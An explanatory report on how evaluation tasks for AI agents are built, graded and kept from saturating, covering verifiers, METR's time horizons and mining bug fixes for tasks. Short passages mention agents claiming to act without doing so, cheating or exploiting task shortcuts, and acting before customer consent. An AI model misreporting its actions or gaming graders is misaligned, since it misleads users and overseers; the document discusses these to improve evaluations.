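# Making more and harder evaluation tasks for AI agents

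## What an agent evaluation task consists of

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, runs code or operates a computer, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Evaluators measure what an agent can do by giving it tasks in a computer environment and counting how many it completes. A suite is a set of tasks scored together, and a benchmark is a published suite. Developers use the scores to compare models, find weaknesses and judge whether a new model has gained a dangerous skill.

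The best agents now score near the maximum on many evaluation suites within months. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that are harder than the old ones, correctly graded and varied enough to be worth running. Experts write some of these tasks, others come from records of real work, and language models increasingly generate the rest.

An agent task has more parts than an exam question, which needs only its text and an answer key. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark of 89 hand-written tasks in which the agent works at a command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts for its tasks: an instruction in plain language, a container (a sealed, disposable computer system) that holds the starting files, tests that check the result, and a solution that shows one valid way to do the job. Harbor, a framework for running such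 tasks, stores them as a directory of files so that anyone can restart a task from the same state. The evaluator must also decide which tools the agent may use and how much time or how many steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it may use.

### One task from start to verdict

An invented example, set at an airline's customer-service desk, shows how the parts of a task work together. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept it. The environment, meaning the files, databases or programs in which the agent acts, is a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

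A customer, Dana Reyes, holds an economy ticket from Boston to Denver on the morning of 14 May and wants to leave after noon instead. In the starting state, the database has her on flight 112 and lists three direct flights that afternoon. The cheapest has no seats left, flight 318 costs $20 more than her current ticket, and flight 340 costs $95 more.

A second language model plays Dana. Its instruction, which the agent never sees, is to ask for the cheapest direct flight with a free seat after noon, to refuse any connection and to pay with the one card on file. The task's author has to specify all of this because if Dana could choose between two cards, she might name a different one in each attempt, and no single final database would be correct. Yao and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by writing an instruction, running an agent on it, reading the conversation and rewording the instruction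 until they were sure that only one outcome was possible.

The agent receives the airline's policy and a set of tools. Under the policy, it may change economy tickets but not basic economy ones, and it must get a clear yes from the customer before it alters a booking. Some tools only read the database, for instance to look up a reservation or search for direct flights, while others write to it, such as the tool that replaces the flights in a reservation. Yao and colleagues allow at most 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer.

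In a good attempt, the agent looks up the booking, checks the fare class, searches the afternoon flights, skips the full one and offers flight 318 for $20 more. Dana agrees. The agent calls the tool that changes the reservation and charges her card, and the conversation ends.

The verifier, a program or judging model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is a program. It takes a fresh copy of the database and applies the reference solution, a solution known to the task's author. In this case, the solution is a single change that replaces flight 112 with flight 318 and charges $20 to the card. The verifier compares the result with the database the agent left behind, finds them identical and returns a pass. The agent would also have passed if it had first looked at connecting flights or needed twice as many messages. It would have failed if it had put Dana on flight 340, or if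 it had told her the change was made without calling the tool. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, gives the database precedence over the conversation because an agent can easily claim to have acted, and only the database shows whether it did.

A reference solution that passes the verifier also proves that the task can be done and that the grading works at least once, as Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Task authors often also run an agent, called a solver, on a candidate task to learn whether the task can be solved and how hard it is. Yao and colleagues ran a solver more than 40 times on each of their 115 retail tasks and rechecked every task that it rarely or never solved, in case the task itself was faulty.

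### Three ways to grade

The flight change uses final-state grading. This usefully leaves the agent free to choose its own steps, but the verifier doesn't check them. If the agent had rebooked Dana before she said yes, the database would still match and the attempt would pass, even though it broke the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own benchmark. A fixed target can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes an attempt at a τ²-bench flight booking in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen, but the verifier marked the attempt as a failure.

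For programming tasks, evaluators mostly rely on unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check its behaviour. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, an attempt passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the ones that succeeded still do. Unit tests are fast and cheap to run, and they give the same result every time. But they can depend on details missing from the instructions. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench that found a task whose instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere would fail.

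Many tasks, such as writing a market analysis, leave no database to compare and no code to run. For these, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge the result against it. Unlike a fixed test, the model can handle answers that differ widely in form. But it can also judge the same work differently each time, so Anthropic advises checking it closely against human experts before trusting it. Its guide generally recommends grading with a program where that is enough and with a model otherwise, while people check a sample.

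The grades on a rubric's criteria still have to be combined into one result. *sudo L7* (2026), a suite of 60 tasks at the level of a senior software engineer, sorts its criteria by importance and passes an attempt only if it meets every "crux" and every "critical" criterion. It also computes a partial-credit score, but its leaderboard ranks models only by passes. The case for partial credit is stronger for longer tasks. A task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) can take an agent hundreds of steps, and a single pass or fail at the end would not distinguish an agent that failed early from one that nearly finished. The benchmark therefore divides each task into intermediate targets and grades those.

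### The pass rate, and what else goes into it

The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, on one task or across a whole suite. An agent's behavior can vary between attempts, so evaluators usually run the agent several times on each task and average the results.

An average pass rate can hide unreliability, which is a serious problem for a customer-service agent. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent passes the same task k times in a row. For a task with c passes in n attempts, they divide the number of ways to choose k of the c passes by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, then average the results over all tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of passing a given task has about a 42% chance of passing it three times in a row. Over a whole suite, the drop is often smaller. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark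 of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a pass rate of 65.3% in its best configuration and passed 52.7% of tasks on all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 28% if every task had offered the same 65.3% chance, so the model evidently passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

"Best configuration" matters here because evaluators always test a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a budget. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, defines an agent as the pair of model and harness and states that its scores measure both. The harness can change a score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% on *ShellBench* in a harness called Pi, but 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Another model in the comparison, Muse Wonder 1.0, did best in Claude Code, so evaluators cannot pick one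 harness that is best for every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, where the model scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also notes that papers present differences of 2 to 4 points as real advances between models.

The model affects scores more than the harness does, at least in evaluations that varied both. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the scores of twelve models run in the same harness spanned 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 4.9 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2. A wide gap in pass rates is therefore good evidence of a difference between models, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence if the harnesses differ.

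The time budget is also part of the task. Attempts in *sudo L7* may last five hours. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents hunt for bugs in interactive software, tried several time limits on 40 tasks and found that pass rates rose between 20 and 40 minutes and then stopped rising. With a 20-minute limit, the benchmark would have measured speed as well as skill. Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts attempts that were cut off or could not be graded. When the provider of Gemini 4 Argon refused two attempts partway through, *FrontierCS 2* counted them as failures, whereas *sudo L7* leaves out an attempt if repeated runs yield no valid grade.

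### Why one task costs so much

An exam question needs only a question and an answer, but the flight-change task needs a working airline environment with a database, tools and a policy, as well as a solution, a verifier and an instruction that leads to one outcome. All of these parts have to agree with one another. If flight 318 has no free seat, for example, the task is broken even if the instruction is clear.

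Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, though rare software-engineering tasks cost $20,000. The environment can cost extra. They cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack would cost around $300,000. They add that mathematics problems are comparatively easy to produce because they need a checkable answer but no elaborate environment.

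Agent evaluation tasks can take a lot of labour to make. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks, each with a request, a list of expected outputs, a rubric and grading scripts. A separate panel of four reviewed each task and sent it back for revision unless all four approved it. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites more than 40 hours of work by software maintainers for each task in FrontierCode, a programming benchmark.

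Automation reduces the cost of making tasks but doesn't eliminate it. The same paper describes a pipeline that turned 338 recorded coding sessions into 242 finished tasks. Its models read about 4.4 billion tokens, roughly 18 million per finished task, although nine-tenths of that was text they had already processed. Writing and calibrating the tests used for grading took 58% of all the pipeline's tokens, while rebuilding the environments took 2.5%. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) used a model to build tasks for personal assistants, at $35 to $40 and one to two hours per accepted task, with people reviewing each one. The project stopped at 40 tasks partly because of the expense.

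*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest cost, about $2.50 for each customer-service task generated. The tasks use the existing environments of τ²-bench, where the databases, tools and policies were already in place. Tasks in a new setting would cost more, because someone must first build the setting.

### Tasks for training and tasks for testing

Developers also train agents on tasks with these same parts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to feed tasks in Harbor's format, with their instruction, container and verifier, directly into a training run. An employee of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain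 that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

Tasks need the right level of difficulty for both training and testing. A common training method compares a model's successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Similarly, a test task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, cannot show which agent is better.

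Keren and colleagues name three properties a good suite must have. Validity means that an agent can solve each task as stated and that the verifier accepts correct attempts and rejects wrong ones. Difficulty means that the tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant skills and situations the suite tests. For example, fifty tasks about changing flights, however hard, would leave most of an airline desk's work untested.

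A fixed suite of tasks becomes easier for agents as they improve, even when nobody has made a mistake. Eventually the suite reaches saturation, the state in which the best models all score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart.

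## When a suite of tasks stops telling models apart

People often call a benchmark saturated once a model scores above 90% or beats the average person. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the best models' scores to be close enough that chance could explain the differences, and also near the highest score achievable in practice.

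When the scores are tied but still well below that ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead. On LiveBench, a benchmark whose authors regularly add new questions, the top five models in their data scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 79%. The benchmark no longer separated those five, but a better model could still score higher because about a fifth of the marks remained unearned.

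The definition does not use human scores. Even if every model beats people on a benchmark, evaluators can still use it to rank the models as long as their scores clearly differ. Reliable human scores are also often missing.

Saturation also doesn't prove that models have mastered a skill. The tasks may cover only a small part of it, or faulty grading may hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. Such tests can cap models at the same score, largely regardless of how well they program.

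### An index of saturation

To measure how tightly the best models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth model with the size of gap that chance alone would produce. They start with the standard error of each score, which is roughly how far the score would move if evaluators drew a different set of tasks of the same kind. For a score s, written as a fraction, they use

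SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

Here n is the number of items in the benchmark and n_eff is an "effective" number that they substitute for it. They square the standard errors of the first and fifth scores, add them and take the square root, which gives the standard error of the gap. Dividing the gap by this number gives R, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues class a value of at least 0.7 as high and a value of at least 0.9 as very high.

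For example, the best model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22, so the standard error of the gap is 0.034. The gap is 0.01, or 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92.

A standard calculation would use all 500 problems. Akhtar and colleagues take the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have standard errors so small that they would rarely count as saturated. That is a practical reason to shrink n, but not a reason to choose 0.5 as the exponent, and the choice of exponent greatly affects the results. The last column below shows the same formula with every item counted.

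| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model (points) | Index as published | Index with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

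The change keeps the benchmarks in the same order but reclassifies most of them. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern across their whole sample. The two versions of the index ranked benchmarks very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

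It also measures only the spread of the scores. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score achieved so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always near it. This is why LiveBench, where the models had stalled at 79%, gets a higher value than MATH-500, where they were close to the maximum possible score.

### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They reviewed 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and kept mainly benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, origin and known faults.

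Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share at 0.7 or above was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those older than five years. That difference could be due to chance, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the study considered all the properties together. The other was size, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. But the formula for the index includes size, so a larger benchmark gets a lower index even when the models' scores are the same.

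The study also found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues had expected synthetic benchmarks, which models or programs generate, to saturate fastest, but these also had low saturation. Most of them were recent, however, so developers had had little time to improve on them. It is therefore unclear whether generated tasks saturate faster or slower than human-written ones.

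Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But their sample contained only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench provide stronger evidence. Both add new questions over time, partly to keep the answers out of training data, yet the top models' scores were still close together. New questions of the same difficulty can stop a model from scoring well by memory, but a model that can solve the old ones will usually solve the new ones too.

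Only four of the 60 benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Most of the rest ask for a single answer. So the study is good evidence that saturation is common, but weak evidence about what keeps an agent suite from saturating.

### What more tasks buy

If chance is hiding a real difference between two models, evaluators can add tasks until the difference shows. Suppose one agent passes 92% of a suite and another passes 90%, and treat the two scores as independent. By the usual 95% standard, the gap counts as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors:

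0.02 > 1.96 × √( (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / n )

This requires n to be about 1,570 tasks. With the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, the gap would have to be about 8 points. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard quoted, 1,570 tasks would cost between about $300,000 and $3 million. (Under the square-root rule in the saturation index, the same two agents would need about 2.5 million tasks, which shows how severe that rule is.)

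If the true gap is exactly two points, the measured gap will fall below the threshold about half the time by chance, even with 1,570 tasks. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs roughly 3,200 tasks. Comparing the agents task by task reduces the number of tasks needed, because the agents' scores are not independent and both tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

Harder tasks can reduce the number needed much further. If the same two agents scored 60% and 45% on a harder suite, about 84 tasks would be enough to tell them apart. Both agents pass most of the tasks in a nearly saturated suite, so adding more tasks like those shows very little about which agent is better.

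### How METR ran out of long tasks

The best-documented case of an agent suite losing its ability to tell models apart comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the shortest take a person about a second.

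In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because an instruction was confusing, a scoring program had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

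METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of those 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Normally it pays experienced professionals to do a task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR later calculated that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

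The larger suite was hard enough for frontier models for only a few weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes it as "now nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, passed over 80% of the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay written by a METR staff member in a personal capacity, gives the model's time horizon as 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. That limit is at least twice the length of any task in the suite, since none is longer than 30 hours.

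In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of time-horizon measurements. On the same day, it posted a warning there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The news site The Decoder reported that METR estimated the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours". METR had too few long tasks to measure how far above that minimum the horizon was.

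On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, which suggests that the models could not yet write METR's next suite unaided.

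### Why the estimates came to depend on the curve

A shortage of hard tasks also makes the results more sensitive to the statistical method. To find a time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's success rate from the length of the task, then reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, the data largely determine where the crossing falls. For the strongest models, the suite has few longer tasks, so the crossing depends heavily on the steepness of the curve, which depends partly on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

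In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of the newest models. Its fitting program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the newest models' horizons by up to 20%, while the horizons of earlier language models changed less.

Near the limit of a suite, a better record can produce a lower estimated time horizon. As an experiment, described in its note on the correction, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The real record contained a few failures on very easy tasks, which the fitting program could only accommodate by flattening the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

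Other defensible choices change the estimate by similar amounts. Fitting a different type of curve can lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on five public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

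The human completion times are also uncertain. METR expects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this lowers the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. But in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

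Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

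METR says most of the alternatives it tried stay inside its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. Estimates of the speed of progress seem more reliable. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for forecasts of the general trend, but it is little help in determining what a particular model can do.

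### Lower bounds and safety claims

When an agent passes nearly every task in a suite, the result gives a lower bound on its ability but doesn't show how much more it can do. This is a nuisance for evaluators who only want to rank models. It is more serious for safety, because developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its dangerous abilities remain below some threshold. To support that argument with tests, they need tasks that a dangerous model would pass and their own model fails, and a saturated suite has hardly any of those left.

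Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level of ability in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. For AI research, this meant being able to do the entire job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. Anthropic had used its tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of them. It therefore based its decision on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

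The researchers were probably right, since they knew both the model and the job. But their survey gives people outside the company much weaker evidence than a test they could rerun, because they have to trust the opinions of 16 employees about their employer's product.

An agent that has an ability can still score low because of a poor harness, a short time limit or a broken verifier, so a developer has to rule these out before treating the score as an upper bound. Passes establish a lower bound only if the agent didn't cheat, which is why METR looks for cheating before it publishes a result. The lower bound also applies only to similar work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

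Restoring an upper bound is expensive and slow. The essay calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Models might saturate the suite before it is finished. If progress continues at its current rate, the essay forecasts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. This is one person's forecast, but METR's suite was nearly saturated about a month after it was enlarged.

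Measuring agents in real use instead of on a suite also has problems. METR had been running a controlled trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, and its *Progress Report* calls the method unreliable for current models. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

### The remaining uses of a saturated suite

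Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, saturation can simply mean that the best models have acquired the skill. METR's results also hold under some harsh assumptions. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight, some models still had horizons above eight hours, so wildly exaggerated task times cannot explain the long horizons.

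Developers also have practical reasons to keep running an old suite. It can still tell smaller and cheaper models apart, and a sudden drop in score is a sign that an update has broken something. Two agents with the same average may still differ on pass^k, the stricter measure of repeated success.

A saturated test can still be useful for safety. Passing nearly every task in a well-made test of a dangerous skill is strong evidence that a model has the skill, so its developer can tighten the safeguards without waiting for a harder test.

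## Tasks written by experts or taken from recorded work

When an evaluation suite runs out of hard tasks, its owners can pay experts to write new ones or convert recorded work into tasks. Neither method relies on a model to invent the task. Paying experts gives evaluators more control over what a task tests and how they grade it, but far more recorded work is available.

### METR's bounty

In 2023, METR began offering the public money for new tasks. An idea earned a 10% chance of $200 if METR developed it further, and a detailed specification earned $200. In early 2024, METR set the base price for a finished and tested task at three times the cost of hiring a person to do it. A task that would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour therefore earned $3,000. METR might add 50% if the task tested a skill for which METR needed more tasks and agents were unlikely to have memorised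 the solution.

METR wanted tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, ideally more than six, and in some cases more than 20. It planned to extrapolate from the scores, so it also wanted difficulty spread evenly across the suite. If a suite has many easy tasks, many very hard ones and few in between, a steadily improving agent's score will jump, stall and jump again, which makes the trend hard to see. METR also wanted the range of difficulty to be wide enough that an agent that passed most of the tasks would seem quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk, and an agent that made almost no progress would seem very unlikely to. It collected the hardest tasks first because it is easy to make a hard task easier, for example by supplying part of the solution.

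METR also asked for variety in what makes the tasks hard. If every task depends on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing can raise the score on all of them. METR preferred the ordinary obstacles of real work, such as faulty software installations, messy data and unhelpful search results, to a single clever puzzle.

### From an idea to a timed task

Under the bounty's rules, a task's author first specifies the environment, the instruction, the steps a solution requires, the scoring and the time a person would need. After METR approves this, the author writes the code that sets up the environment and, where possible, scores the result. Someone else, given only the instruction, then attempts the task and logs their progress every half hour. The author also supplies a full walkthrough and at least five sample results of varying quality, so that METR can check the scoring.

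METR expected this testing to be a substantial part of the work. An agent can fail because a file is missing or the scoring program is too strict about format, and it can pass by finding a shortcut that the task's author overlooked.

The price depended on how long the task would take a person, which gave task writers a reason to overstate the time, so independent timing is important. METR timed people on many of the tasks in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which became the main part of its time-horizon suite. David Rein, who led HCAST, explained the method in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast, recorded in September 2025. METR looks for people with the expertise the job would normally require and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow worker. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two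 times, so attempts of two and eight hours give four hours instead of the ordinary average of five.

Rein roughly estimated that timing people on HCAST cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He thought creating the tasks was even more expensive and difficult. But timing gets harder as tasks get longer, because METR needs people with rarer skills, who charge more and fail more often. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it can pay for days of work without getting a time it can use.

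### Tasks that last for days

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company ByteDance, presents 134 much longer tasks, each giving an agent at least 12 hours of work. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320 hours. With help from specialists, they looked for tasks where no current agent could reach the maximum score and where an agent could keep improving. The set has 39 tasks in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games.

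In one task, the agent has to use the detectors' data to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It works in one container and submits results to another, which holds the hidden grading program and returns a score. The agent can therefore learn from its mistakes but can't read or alter the grader. One agent submitted 224 results in 12 hours and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

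Across all 134 tasks, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. To test whether such long runs reveal anything that shorter ones miss, Zhu and colleagues compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so the agent benefited from building on its earlier work. But long tasks take a lot of agent time, more than 4,800 hours to give one model three attempts at every task.

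The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated computer network for testing attacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. A model first completed all the steps in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the result was 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate rose.

### How a bug fix becomes a task

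Software projects provide the largest supply of recorded work. A project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Users report bugs there as "issues", and developers propose fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic way to turn these records into tasks. The program looks for accepted pull requests that resolve an issue and add or change tests. It uses the issue as the instruction, the code before the fix as the starting state, the changes to the tests as the verifier, and the remaining changes as the reference solution.

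To get the old code running, a language model then reads the project's installation notes, writes installation commands and corrects them when they produce errors. The program runs the tests before and after applying the fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails at first, the fix makes every failing test pass, and the tests that already passed still do.

Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests to Python projects. About 153,400 met the basic criteria, and 21,336 became working tasks. Only 31% of repositories had at least one task for which the installation step succeeded. They selected 294 of the working tasks for a benchmark and kept the rest mainly for training.

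Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the method to 20 programming languages and reported how many pull requests passed each filter.

| Filter | Pull requests left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | – |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Resolves a recorded issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Project is popular and active enough | 583,809 | 72% |
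| Code runs and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue is clear enough to work from | 33,049 | 80% |
| Tests give the same result three times | 32,079 | 97% |

Only about one pull request in 920 became a task, but automation made this affordable. The model calls for the installation step cost about $1,900, or roughly six cents per finished task. Building and testing the environments also took 26,400 hours of computing. Even so, each task cost far less than a commissioned one, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

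Evaluators could probably raise the yield by paying for more attempts per repository. In a trial on 103 projects, the best version of the installation agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with ten. The team allowed only one attempt per repository in the full run to save money.

Requiring each pull request to resolve a recorded issue removes nine-tenths of the candidates that have tests. The team also built another 120,000 tasks without this requirement, using a model to write the missing instructions from each pull request's description and code. These tasks are therefore partly synthetic. A second model checked 509 of the instructions and judged that 23% revealed some details of the solution and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

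### New tasks every month

Developers keep fixing bugs, so evaluators can keep collecting new tasks from the fixes. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark SWE-bench-Live for this purpose and planned to update it every month. They started with 8,577 popular Python repositories, of which 3,316 were active enough, and 2,609 of those had a suitable licence. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories.

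Old code often breaks when installed alongside newer versions of the packages it depends on. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues made their installer ignore any package version released after the code it was installing. This lets an agent rebuild an environment from a year or two earlier without a person working out which versions are compatible.

The issues in the first release date from January 2024 to April 2025, or about 84 tasks a month. One month's tasks are enough to distinguish agents that score about 15 points apart, but not agents within a couple of points of each other.

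New tasks are not necessarily harder. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a similar share of issues from each quarter. The size of the fix mattered much more. The agent solved 48% of the issues whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files or to more than 100 lines. The median fix in the benchmark changes only 24 lines. Today's agents are much stronger than that one, so anyone collecting hard tasks this way will have to pick out the unusually large fixes and discard most of the rest.

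### Tasks from terminal recordings

Developers also record their command-line sessions and share them on a site called asciinema. Each recording is a text log of the commands and the computer's responses. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,870 of these recordings and built tasks from the usable ones.

They first discarded recordings that contained personal information or destructive commands, used full-screen programs such as text editors, or depended on something that could not be reproduced, which left 9,492. Unlike a bug fix, a recording comes without a stated goal, starting files or tests, so models had to supply all three. A model inferred what the developer was trying to achieve, wrote an instruction describing the desired result, and extracted a clean list of commands as the reference solution. An agent then rebuilt the environment until those commands ran,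 and succeeded for 5,035 recordings.

The agent also wrote the tests and tried them out. Every test had to pass after the full solution and fail when nothing had been done, and at least one had to fail after an incomplete solution. In total, 1,530 tasks met these conditions. Four of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand and repaired some of the environments.

Three of the researchers also compared 150 tasks with the original recordings and judged, by majority vote, that 90.7% of them were faithful to what the developer was doing.

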